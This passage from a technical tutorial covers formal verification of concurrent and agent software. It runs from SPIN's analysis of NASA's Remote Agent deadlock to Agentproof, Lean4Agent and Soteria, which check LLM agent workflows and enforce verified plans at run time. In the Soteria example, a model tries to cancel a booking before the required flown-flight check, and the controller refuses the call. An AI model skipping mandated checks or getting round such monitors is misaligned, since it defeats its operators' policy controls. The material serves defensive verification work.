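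The model must also include whatever supplies the program's inputs, because otherwise its behaviour is partly undefined. In the Remote Agent model, an environment process represented the spacecraft and could break a condition while the daemon was running.

The researchers wrote their model in PROMELA, the input language of a checker called SPIN. Given a model and a property that should hold, SPIN starts from the initial state and follows every possible transition. When either of two tasks could act next, it tries both. It records the global states it has visited so it doesn't search the same one twice. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to the violation.

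An interleaving is one possible order for the steps of several tasks. Two tasks of ten steps each have C(20, 10) = 184,756 interleavings. Each task has only 11 possible positions, counting the start and the end, so the two together have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. If the tasks share no data, every interleaving passes only through those combinations, and a checker that records the states it has visited has only 121 to check. Shared data increase the number of states, because the result then depends on which task acted first. SPIN also saves work by skipping some interleavings that differ only in the order of independent steps, such as two tasks each updating a private variable.

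A test, by contrast, follows one interleaving per run. The scheduler picks it, and the tester usually can't control or repeat the choice.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property states that nothing bad ever happens. For example, the engineers wanted every task to release its locks before it ended. Havelund and colleagues put this into the model as an assertion at the end of each task. As a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, it would be

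□(ended → ¬holds_lock).

The symbol □ means "always", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that at every moment, if the task has ended, it holds no lock. A finite run can refute a safety property by ending in the forbidden state. The refund machine's main rule has the same form, □(paying → approved).

A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. The engineers also wanted every task that relied on a broken condition to be told about it and stopped. In symbols, this is

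□(broken → ◇informed),

where ◇ means "eventually". In words, whenever a condition is broken, the tasks that rely on it will at some later point have been informed.

A counterexample to this property must show that the tasks are never informed, because in a finite run where they haven't been informed yet, the message could still come. In a model with finitely many states, any run that continues forever must revisit a state, so the checker looks for a path into a loop that can repeat endlessly without the message. A path without the message into a state where every task is stuck is also a counterexample.

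To find such a path, SPIN converts the negation of the property into a small state machine. For the formula above, this machine needs only two states. It starts in the first and may move to the second when a condition breaks. It can stay in the second only while the tasks have not been informed. SPIN runs this machine in step with the program, and any run that lets it stay in the second state forever violates the property.

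Liveness properties have two practical weaknesses. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a message that arrives after a year satisfies the formula. A liveness property can also fail for an uninteresting reason, such as a scheduler that never runs the daemon. A tutorial by Havelund, Pecheur and colleagues (2000) shows the usual remedy for this second problem, a fairness condition. The checker considers only runs in which some stated condition keeps recurring, for example that each process gets a turn.

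### An event between the check and the wait

The daemon's code is short enough to follow by hand. Simplified, it is:

```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair mismatches
    if the event counter equals my saved count:
        wait for an event
    else:
        save the new count
```

Every event raised the counter by one and woke any task that was already waiting for that event. The programmers had added the counter so that the daemon would not miss events that arrived while it was busy. SPIN nevertheless found a run in which it missed one. With invented numbers for the counter, the run goes like this:

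| Step | What happens | Event counter | Daemon's saved count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon finds the table and database consistent | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | It compares the counts, finds them equal and decides to wait | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | The scheduler pauses the daemon; a condition breaks and an event signals it | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | The daemon continues and starts to wait | 6 | 5 |

The event in step 3 did not wake the daemon, because the daemon was not yet waiting. The counter recorded the event, but the daemon had already checked the counter. Another event would wake the daemon, which would then detect the broken condition. If no other event comes, the daemon waits forever and the tasks continue to rely on a condition that no longer holds.

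Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the check and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. An event can then arrive only before the check, which detects it from the counter, or after the wait has begun, when it wakes the daemon.

### Five errors, four of them in concurrency

The 1997 analysis found five errors. Three, including the missed event, violated the liveness property, and one violated the safety property. The fifth made the program execute some code twice, which wasted a little time but did no harm.

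*Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) reports five concurrency errors, while *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* (Havelund and Visser) reports four. The detailed list supports a count of four concurrency errors and one inefficiency.

The safety violation also depended on timing. If a condition stopped holding just as a task was about to release its lock on that condition, the daemon could interrupt the task, which then ended without releasing the lock. The programmers had anticipated interruptions and made interrupted tasks release their locks, but this protection did not cover an interruption during the release itself.

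Most of the effort went into writing the model. Two researchers spent six weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP to 500 lines of PROMELA. Checking took about another week. Each search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took between half a second and 20 seconds. Havelund and Visser recall that the LISP was undocumented and used many layers of macros. Understanding and translating it was harder than deciding what to leave out.

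The Remote Agent programmers thought other methods would probably have missed the five errors SPIN found, but nobody searched the same code by other methods for comparison. Conventional testing found far more errors overall, though SPIN was used on only one part of the Executive, and for errors that tests are especially likely to miss. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports more than 800 bugs found and fixed in six months, mostly with simple simulators. Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 over 18 months, perhaps because they counted differently.

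### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, its team saw that it had not, as planned, ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting. The Executive was stuck, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information and then stopped the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that executed plans.

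Two tasks, A and B, depended on each other's events. The deadlock needed only this order of steps:

1. A checks for a new event from B, finds none and decides to wait.
2. Before A starts waiting, B sends its event, which wakes nobody.
3. B waits for A's next event.
4. A starts waiting for B.

This is the same error as the daemon's, but it is more serious here. Any later change on board would have woken the daemon, whereas only B could wake A, and B was waiting for A.

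The failure had not occurred in ground tests. Havelund and colleagues cite over 300 hours of system-level testing, and Nayak and colleagues write that the two tasks had raced thousands of times on the ground without this outcome. If 3,000 independent races all go well, the chance of failure per race is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies to the flight only if the timings on the spacecraft match those on the test equipment, and timing depends on the operating system, the hardware and the other tasks running. Havelund and colleagues confirm that the conditions in flight had not been anticipated in testing.

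The team wrote a correction the same day, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because it had received too little testing and the error was unlikely to recur. On Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still in place and met the remaining objectives. During that run, a fault appeared in supporting software outside Remote Agent, where even a perfect check of the Executive would not have found it. The software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's startup sequence.

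The 1997 analysis did not prevent the deadlock because the faulty code was written after the analysis ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they were evaluating the method and had neither the task nor the staff to check the whole Executive. They had presented their results at the *SPIN98 Workshop* (1998) six months before the in-flight experiment. The programmers therefore had an explanation of the error and a remedy, but no check that would run again when the code changed.

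### Finding the error again in a weekend

On the Friday after the failure, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the source code without saying where the error was. The group set out to find it before the team came back on Monday. Some members read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and passed these to the others on Saturday without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the others had written a small model in Java. Their new tool, Java PathFinder, translated the Java into PROMELA, and SPIN reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

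Deciding what to keep in this model took about two hours, but comparing that with the 12 person-weeks of 1997 overstates the improvement. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. People found the suspicious code by reading it, and the checker then proved that it could deadlock. The proof is useful because it lists the steps to the deadlock, which a programmer can dismiss less easily than a suspicion, but it does not show that the tool could have found the error in the whole Executive.

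The group still had to translate LISP into Java by hand, although Java PathFinder was supposed to make manual translation unnecessary. Havelund and Visser thought the 1997 work might have taken a single day if the programmer had done the checking with automatic translation and some help with abstraction, but they did not test this estimate.

### How the number of states grows

The refund machine from the first section shows why the researchers could not check everything. It allows three tries at the identity check, so its counter of failed checks has four possible values, from 0 to 3. With six named states, that gives 6 × 4 = 24 combinations. Only 19 are reachable, because the counter reaches 3 only as the machine enters FAILED, but 24 is a convenient upper limit.

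Two workers that each run such a machine have 24 × 24 = 576 combinations, and *n* workers have 24ⁿ:

| Workers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 24 | 576 | 13,824 | 7,962,624 | about 63 trillion |

A checker that visited 10 million combinations a second would need over two months to check the ten workers, and it would probably run out of memory long before then. Researchers call this growth in combinations the state explosion.

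A small addition to a single machine can also multiply its possible states. If events wait in a queue that holds at most two, and there are seven kinds of event, the queue has 1 + 7 + 49 = 57 possible contents, so the maximum number of states for one worker rises from 24 to 24 × 57 = 1,368.

These numbers are less of a problem when no worker can affect another, because a checker can then examine one worker and apply the result to all ten. It has to examine workers together only where they share something, such as Remote Agent's lock table or Symphony's ticket claims, which a single orchestrator owns.

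### What abstraction can hide

Abstraction makes a model smaller by leaving out details. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues kept the operations on the lock table and left out most of the rest. They also limited the number of tasks and conditions, so the model could not reveal an error that required more tasks than it contained. They made these choices informally and acknowledge that they may have missed errors in the LISP code. They confirmed that the errors they did find were real by comparing each one with the original code, which makes a violation in such a model more reliable than a clean result.

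The program's event counter could grow without limit, which gave the program infinitely many states. In the 1999 model, the researchers made the counter go from 0 to 1 to 2 and then back to 0. After exactly three events, the counter is back at its old value, so a task in the model does not detect the events, whereas the real task would detect them and continue. This simplification can cause a false alarm, and it can also hide an error that occurs only after the real task has continued.

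The group later tried a safer method, predicate abstraction, on the same code. Their tool removes the counters and keeps only the answers to selected yes/no questions, such as whether the task's saved count equals the event counter. If they are equal and an event arrives, the answer becomes "no". If they already differ, the tool may be unable to determine whether another event will make them equal, so the checker tries both answers.

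The abstract program can do everything the real one can, and probably more. A property that holds in every run of the abstract program therefore also holds in the real one, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. The user still has to choose good questions, because if they are too crude, the checker can't establish the property even when it is true.

The same idea can be used to check a controller that contains a language model. The checker can leave out the conversation and let the language model propose any event at any time. If the controller still cannot reach PAYING without approval, the result holds for every output of any language model that can affect the controller only through those events.

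Liveness is harder to establish this way. If the language model may do anything, it can keep asking the customer questions and never report `details_given`, so the checker will find that a refund might never finish. The designer could assume that the model will eventually report `details_given`, but the check would not support that assumption. A limit on the number of rounds, like the limit of eight in Stately's support agent, is better because the controller enforces it.

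### When the checked table is the table that runs

The researchers checked a hand-written model of Remote Agent, but the spacecraft ran LISP code. The two could differ if the researchers made a mistake in the translation or left out a detail, or if somebody changed the code later, which mattered most in this case.

An explicit state machine can narrow this gap because a checker can read the same table that the controller follows, without translation. The check can run automatically after every edit to the table, which prevents a new transition from going unchecked for two years because a research project has ended. For a machine the size of the refund agent, the check takes far less than a second. Agentproof, described in the next section, checks the workflow graphs of language-model agents before they run.

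Engineers took a related approach to another part of Deep Space 1, its fault protection. They drew it as statecharts and generated the code from them, according to *NASA Uses Stateflow and Simulink Coder to Generate Fault-Protection Code*, a page by MathWorks, which sells these tools. The engineers didn't have to translate the statecharts into code by hand, but they still depended on the code generator.

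Havelund and Visser doubted that checking designs could replace checking programs. They argued that a design detailed enough for a useful check may become almost as complex as the program, and that programmers will then skip the design and write the code. If the code comes from the design, "the design becomes the code", and the checker still has to analyse a program. Their argument applies to state machines whose guards and actions contain a lot of ordinary code. A checker that reads only the transition table must either ignore a guard such as "the refund is within policy" or assume it could be true or false.

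The deadlock also shows a limit of state tables. A table could have stated correctly that A waits for B's event and then continues, but the error was in the code that did the waiting, which a table normally doesn't describe. If a controller stores incoming events in a queue and handles them one at a time, an event that arrives early stays in the queue until the controller reads it. The queue's own code must still combine its check and its wait correctly, but many machines can share that small piece of code, and programmers can examine it thoroughly. Remote Agent's programmers wrote the check and the wait separately in at least two places and made the same mistake in both.

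A queue also can't prevent two machines from waiting for each other if neither has sent anything. A reviewer could see that error in the tables, but only by checking both machines together.

If a team has a language model write the formal model of its existing code, somebody who understands the program would still have to compare the two, as the NASA researchers did with each error they found. An incorrect translation can be a valid model that passes every check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary English into a language for planning problems had the right meaning. The rate for program code may be quite different.

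## Checking workflow graphs before deployment: Agentproof

Two NASA researchers spent six weeks writing a model of part of Remote Agent by hand before it could be checked. Many agents built on language models already contain something close to such a model, because their frameworks store the workflow as a graph. Agentproof, a tool published in March 2026, extracts this graph from agents written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK and checks it before deployment. Its developers estimate that modeling an eight-node email workflow by hand in PROMELA takes about 60 lines, while Agentproof needs one function call.

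A node in the extracted graph can be the entry, an exit, a tool call, a model call, a human step, a router that chooses between branches, or a smaller graph. Nodes correspond to the refund machine's states and edges to its transitions. The graph leaves out the conversation and the values of variables, so the checks cover only the order of steps. Developers can also write a graph directly, so they could define the refund machine without using any of the frameworks. PyPI's *Agentproof* gives a five-node example.

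### Six checks on the shape of the graph

The examples in the last column come from the developers' own test workflows.

| Check | A graph passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable exits | a path leads from the entry to every exit | agents that take turns brainstorming forever |
| Dead ends | every node except an exit has a next node | a drafted email that no later step sends |
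| Way out | a path leads from every reachable node to some exit | the same brainstorming agents |
| Router edges | every edge that leaves a router has a condition | a debate moderator with unconditional edges |
| Tool declarations | every tool node names its tools | a data cleaner with an empty tool list |
| Human step | the graph contains at least one human step | staff onboarding without approval |

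The check for dead ends can't detect the brainstorming loop, because each agent in it has a successor. A graph that passes all six checks may still run forever, because the third check requires only that a way out exists, and the model may never take it.

The last check is weak because a single human step anywhere satisfies it, even one that comes after the payment. A stricter version takes a list of sensitive tools, deletes all human steps from the graph, and searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path to that tool avoids every human step. In the refund machine, after AWAITING_APPROVAL is deleted, the search reaches only COLLECTING, VERIFYING and FAILED, so the payment passes the check.

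These are standard graph searches, and the developers acknowledge that a short script could perform any one of them. LangGraph already looks for orphaned nodes when it compiles a graph, according to LangChain's *Graph API*. Agentproof mainly adds the extraction, which lets the same checks run on four frameworks.

### Rules about the order of steps

Agentproof also has a small policy language with seven forms. In it, `G` means "always" and `F` means "eventually", which the previous section wrote as □ and ◇.

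| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G !a` | *a* never happens |
| `a -> F b` | after *a*, *b* must happen before *a* happens again |
| `a U b` | *a* must hold at every step until *b* happens |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | after *a*, *b* must happen within *k* steps |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | after *a*, *b* and then *c* must happen before *a* happens again |
| `(A) AND (B)` | both rules hold |
| `(A) OR (B)` | at least one rule holds |

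Like SPIN, Agentproof turns each policy into a small state machine, called an automaton. The automaton enters a "violated" state if the workflow's steps break the policy. The simplest policies need two or three states. The same automaton can monitor an agent while it runs.

The form `a -> F b` is weaker than it looks, because the automaton reports a violation only when *a* happens a second time without *b* in between. One of the developers' example policies for deployment approval is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. This requires approval after deployment, which is the wrong order if the approval is meant to prevent a bad release. A run that deploys once and ends without approval also never reaches the violated state, so a workflow could pass this policy without any approval.

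### No payment before approval, step by step

None of the seven forms directly expresses the refund machine's main rule. `U` comes closest, but its first part would have to be "no payment", and the language allows negation only after `G`. The developers list rules that refer to the past among the features their language lacks. The underlying method can handle the rule, however, and its automaton has only three states:

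| State of the automaton | Next state after a human step | After a payment | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| not asked | asked | violated | not asked |
| asked | asked | asked | asked |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The checker pairs each node of the workflow with a state of the automaton. Let σ(*v*) be the kind of step at node *v*, and δ the automaton's transition function. From a pair (*v*, *q*), every edge from *v* to a node *u* leads to the pair (*u*, δ(*q*, σ(*u*))). The search starts at the entry and follows all edges until it finds no new pairs. With six nodes and three automaton states, there can be at most 18 pairs, and the search reaches seven:

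| Workflow node | Automaton | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| COLLECTING | not asked | VERIFYING |
| VERIFYING | not asked | AWAITING_APPROVAL, FAILED |
| AWAITING_APPROVAL | asked | PAYING, CLOSED |
| FAILED | not asked | none |
| PAYING | asked | CLOSED, FAILED |
| CLOSED | asked | none |
| FAILED | asked | none |

FAILED appears twice because a refund can fail before or after a staff member has seen it. No pair contains "violated", so every path to a payment includes a human step.

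Suppose a programmer now adds a mistaken transition from VERIFYING to PAYING. From the pair (VERIFYING, not asked), the search reaches PAYING while the automaton is still in "not asked", so the automaton moves to "violated". The checker then traces its steps back to the start and returns the path

COLLECTING → VERIFYING → PAYING.

If the new edge has a condition like the others, the graph still passes all six structural checks, including the one for a human step, because AWAITING_APPROVAL is still there. Only the policy or the stricter human check finds the error. An edge without a condition would do more damage, because LangChain explains that LangGraph always follows ordinary edges, even when the node also has a conditional edge. The agent would pay every customer who reached VERIFYING, including those who failed the identity check.

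Agentproof derives its events from nodes, so a human step counts as the same event whatever the person decides. If the programmer instead made `refused` lead from AWAITING_APPROVAL to PAYING, the automaton would already be in "asked", and the checker would report no violation. A checker that used the refund table itself could catch this error, because the table gives the event for each transition.

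### Eighteen workflows written for the test

The developers wrote all 18 workflows in their benchmark, six for LangGraph and four for each of the other frameworks. They based them on common patterns and known mistakes from the frameworks' examples and tutorials, and deliberately included structural defects. Five workflows had such defects, and Agentproof found them all. Two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had wrong router edges and one had a tool node without tools. The developers point out that this proportion doesn't show how common such defects are in real use.

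Another check flagged ten workflows for having no human step, which is a defect only if the task needs one. The developers count one of the ten as a false alarm and report a precision of 75%, excluding debatable cases. This implies that only three of the ten were clear defects and six were debatable.

The developers also tested 15 policies on the graphs and on ten random runs of each workflow. The graph search found a path where a drafted email was not reviewed. The random runs missed this problem because none of them took that path.

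Agentproof is fast. On artificial graphs, its structural checks took 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds for 5,000, while the benchmark's workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes. The policy search visited at most 24 pairs. Agentproof avoids the state explosion because it follows one position at a time and ignores the data. For the same reason, it can't find errors that depend on the timing of two parallel branches, like the one that stopped Remote Agent.

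### When the next node is chosen at run time

A language model or ordinary code often picks the next node while the agent runs, so a checker can't determine the choice in advance. The safe approach is to include every choice the program allows in the graph. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this when it extracts graphs from source code. In the paper's example, a research agent can hand its task to a second agent, which can send emails. The code alone doesn't show whether either step will happen, so the graph includes both, and the approval that the email requires.

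Agentproof also treats every conditional edge as possible, even if its condition can never be true, and the developers have not measured how many false alarms this causes. LangGraph can add more false alarms because of how it draws conditional edges. Each conditional edge calls a function that returns the name of the next node. Unless the programmer lists the possible results, LangGraph draws the edge as if it could lead to any node, according to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*. If VERIFYING had such an edge, the graph would include a path to PAYING even if the function never returned PAYING.

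Missing edges are more dangerous. A LangGraph node can also choose its successor by returning a `Command` object, and LangGraph then draws the node's edges from the function's return type annotation. Python doesn't enforce these annotations. If the annotation lists only AWAITING_APPROVAL but the code can also return PAYING, the drawn graph lacks the edge to PAYING. An extractor that relies on the annotation misses that edge too, and the checker can then pass a workflow that can pay without approval. The developers' proof that a clean result covers every run applies only to the graph they extracted, and it stops applying if the program changes its graph during a run and nobody checks the new one.

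Extraction can also misclassify a node. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in the node's name. It would therefore treat AWAITING_APPROVAL as a model call and report that the refund machine has no human step. It would also count `humanize_reply`, a node where a model rewrites a message in a friendlier tone, as a human step. The developers plan to use LangGraph's own interruption markers instead, which should be more reliable.

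Agentproof's extractors found every node and edge in 27 tests, but the tests used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks. Real projects are harder to analyse. Wang, Hou and colleagues ran AgentFlow and two simpler extractors, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on 60 projects from GitHub. AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project, compared with four nodes and no edges for Agent-Wiz, and 2.5 nodes and two edges for Agentic Radar, which failed on 29 projects. These figures somewhat overstate AgentFlow's advantage, because AgentFlow also counts prompts, stored data and the connections between them. AgentFlow and Agentic Radar both found an average of about 11 control-flow edges per project in the projects each tool could analyse. Nobody has published a similar test of Agentproof.

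### Whether strong models make structural mistakes

In *Lean4Agent*, a different team (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced language models "seldom make structural mistakes" when they write workflows, so checking the structure is less useful than it was. Their experiments don't measure how often models make such mistakes, because the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows, discarded those that failed a structural check and tested only the rest. They also give an example of a structural error, in which four parallel searches save results that the next step cannot read.

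Other researchers still find such errors. *Chat2Workflow* (2026), which tested 15 models, reports workflows with isolated nodes and invented connections. *MCPGen* (2026), which tested 11 models, identifies wrongly ordered steps as one of three sources of failure. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. *Chat2Workflow* also supports the view that a correct structure is not enough, since every model wrote more workflows that passed the format check than workflows that completed the task. In one group of tasks, GLM-4.6 passed the format check 46% of the time but completed the task only about 6% of the time.

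If structural mistakes become rare, false alarms become a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented rates, that one workflow in 100 has a defect, and that a checker finds it but also flags 5% of the good ones. About five of every six alarms would then be false, and a team might stop reading them. Agentproof's false-alarm rate therefore matters, but it has not been measured.

The criticism hardly affects the policy checks. The graph with the edge from VERIFYING to PAYING is well formed, so a model that never makes structural mistakes could still add that edge if its instructions did not mention approval. The check takes a fraction of a second, so it is worth running on any workflow that can move money or delete data.

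### What Lean4Agent checks instead

Lean4Agent checks whether each step will have the information it needs. It uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which it should make true. In the refund machine, VERIFYING might require an order number and a customer ID. If the postconditions of COLLECTING covered only the order number, Lean4Agent would report that the customer ID was missing, even though the graph itself has no defect.

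This check assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce an output that satisfies the step's postconditions. A workflow that passes can therefore succeed, but is not guaranteed to. After a run, another part of Lean4Agent examines the record to find the step that failed to meet its postconditions.

To test the check, Wang, Huang and colleagues randomly selected three workflows that passed and three that failed for each of two kinds of task. Five models then ran all of them. The table shows the average success rates.

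| Task | Passed the check | Failed the check | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems from SWE-bench Verified | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 (10.0–19.6) |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 (5.7–13.1) |

Each group had only three workflows, so the difference could partly reflect which ones were selected. Even if all three passing workflows beat all three failing ones, that would happen by chance one time in 20. But the result was similar for paper questions when GPT-5.4 wrote the workflows (40.7% against 29.0%).

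Repairs give more direct evidence that the defects mattered. In one programming workflow, no step had access to the conversation from earlier steps, so the step that tested a fix lacked the details of that fix. After Wang, Huang and colleagues gave the steps a shared conversation, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%, or five and six more problems out of 50. Asking a strong model to review the workflows was less reliable. GPT-5.5 gave the three passing programming workflows lower scores on average than the three failing ones, although it largely agreed with Lean4Agent on the workflows for paper questions.

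Wang, Huang and colleagues also had a model revise workflows after failed runs. The revised workflows solved another 7.5% of the programming problems on average, but a second attempt might have succeeded without any revision. A fairer comparison used 20 paper questions that the agents had first answered wrongly. Workflows revised using Lean4Agent's diagnosis solved about seven percentage points more of them than workflows revised without it, a difference of only one or two questions.

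### What the specifications leave to trust

Lean proves that the conditions fit together, but somebody has to check that they are the right ones. In Lean4Agent, a language model writes them from each step's instructions. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked by hand all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows of the main experiment and found 36 errors, about three per workflow. Correcting the errors did not change any workflow's result, but 34 of them had made a condition too permissive, which can let a flawed workflow pass.

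Some conditions also reflect opinions about good design. One rule for the paper questions requires the agent to judge all answer choices together or each one independently, so that its view of one choice does not influence the next. Of 40 workflows for these questions, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 still failed without the rules that apply to the whole workflow. These rules may be sensible, but a workflow that breaks them can still give correct answers, and another team might write different rules.

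Conditions written in ordinary language, such as whether a run contains enough evidence that a program fix is complete, are the hardest to verify. Of the 1,460 conditions, 158 needed a language model to judge them after the run. If a condition has no exact definition, the check before the run confirms little more than that a variable with the right name exists.

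## Enforcing a verified plan while the agent runs: Soteria

Even if a workflow passes every check before deployment, the model can still request the wrong tool while it runs. In Soteria, a system from Princeton University and Snowflake, a language model first writes a plan for the user's request, and a program verifier tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules of the company using the agent. The controller then checks every tool call before running it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) explains the system with the example of an airline passenger who wants to cancel a reservation.

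### A cancellation plan with conditions on each tool

The airline allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, with a few exceptions, and only if the passenger has not yet flown any flight on the reservation. Soteria needs such rules as formulas. The one about flown flights is

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*d*: NoFlown. *d* ≺ *c* ∧ *d*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *d*.result = true.

In words, before any cancellation, a check on the same reservation must have confirmed that the passenger has flown no part of it. A language model drafts the formulas from the written policy, and people then correct them against the policy, clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline. Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and return a confirmation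 number.

For each request, the planning model writes a state machine in a small programming language. The cancellation plan, without the exceptions, looks like this:

| State | Tool call or condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | look up the reservation | CHECK_FLOWN |
| CHECK_FLOWN | check that the passenger has flown nothing | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | calculate the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
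| CHECK_RULES | 24 hours or less | DO_CANCEL |
| CHECK_RULES | more than 24 hours | NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel the reservation | DONE |

A complete plan also needs a branch for passengers who have already flown. The reservation and the number of hours are extended state, and the two conditions in CHECK_RULES are guards. A person wrote the refund table once for all customers, whereas Soteria's model writes a new plan each time the customer sends a message.

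Standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding are available as sub-plans, which a larger plan can call like a tool. This makes planning much easier. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed number of attempts when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### What Soteria proves before the first call

Soteria uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to prove three properties of a plan:

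1. Every tool call meets the tool's precondition.
2. The plan has no unreachable states and cannot get stuck.
3. Every path through the plan obeys all the policy formulas.

To do this, Soteria works out what must be true of the plan's data in each state *s*, written Σ(*s*). A call with precondition *P* and guard *g* passes if Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* implies *P*. A state with guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ cannot get stuck if Σ(*s*) implies *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ. The refund machine's guards had to meet the same condition, and the two in CHECK_RULES do because they cover every number of hours.

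To check the policy formulas, the verifier adds to the plan an imaginary log that records each relevant call, its inputs and its result. It checks the formulas against this log at every final state. The paper's first version of the cancellation plan went straight from LOOKUP to CHECK_AGE. Its log could contain a cancellation without a check for flown flights, so the proof failed. A plan that made the check but ignored its result would also fail, because the formula requires the result to be true. When a proof fails, Soteria returns the failed formula to the planning model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

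The proof assumes that tools behave as their contracts state and that the plan contains no loops. Dafny may also fail to finish a proof. Soteria can still run a partly verified plan outside its strict mode, with warnings about the unproved rules.

### The model tries to skip the check

In strict mode, the controller runs only calls that the current state of the plan allows. He and colleagues give this example:

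| State | Model's request | Controller's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | look up RES123 | runs the call | CHECK_FLOWN |
| CHECK_FLOWN | cancel RES123 | refuses and lists the available actions | CHECK_FLOWN |
| CHECK_FLOWN | check for flown flights | runs the call; the passenger has flown nothing | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | calculate the hours since booking | runs the call; the result is 12 | CHECK_RULES |
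| CHECK_RULES | none | takes the branch for 24 hours or less | DO_CANCEL |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel RES123 | runs the call | DONE |
| DONE | any further call | drops it silently | DONE |

When the model tries to skip the check, nothing changes in the airline's database, and the list of available actions helps the model choose the right one. Silently dropping calls in DONE, as in SCXML, is less useful because it loses evidence of faults.

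In this mode, the controller refuses calls based on which tool the model requests, but the proof is about cancelling the reservation that the plan has checked. The proof therefore covers the actual call only if the controller also takes the reservation number from the plan's data or checks that the model's number matches it.

Strict mode also blocks harmless requests. If the passenger asks the agent to look up a second reservation, RES456, while the plan is in DO_CANCEL, the controller blocks the lookup. Soteria has a second mode, in which the model sees the plan as a shrinking checklist but may call any tool. A runtime monitor called SpecMonitor adds each proposed call to the run's log and blocks the call if the resulting log would violate a formula. If the agent tries to cancel too early, it receives a message that it must first check for flown flights. This mode resembles the rule that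 blocked unverified writes in the banking experiment, but it also gives the model the plan as advice. Soteria's experiments used this second mode.

### Success, violations and cost

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guardrails. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call, AgentSpec applies fixed rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions during the run. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a formula. The table gives percentages of tasks, and the best baseline in it may be the unguarded agent.

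| Tasks | Model | Unguarded, completed | Unguarded, success | Best baseline, success | Soteria, success | Cost per task in cents, unguarded → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 3.1 → 12.5 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 2.0 → 13.4 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.6 → 13.2 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 31.8 → 79.6 |
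| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 3.6 → 15.4 |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 3.1 → 13.2 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 7.4 → 19.5 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 37.0 → 64.0 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 21.2 → 3.7 |
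| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 34.1 → 8.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 97.2 → 43.1 |

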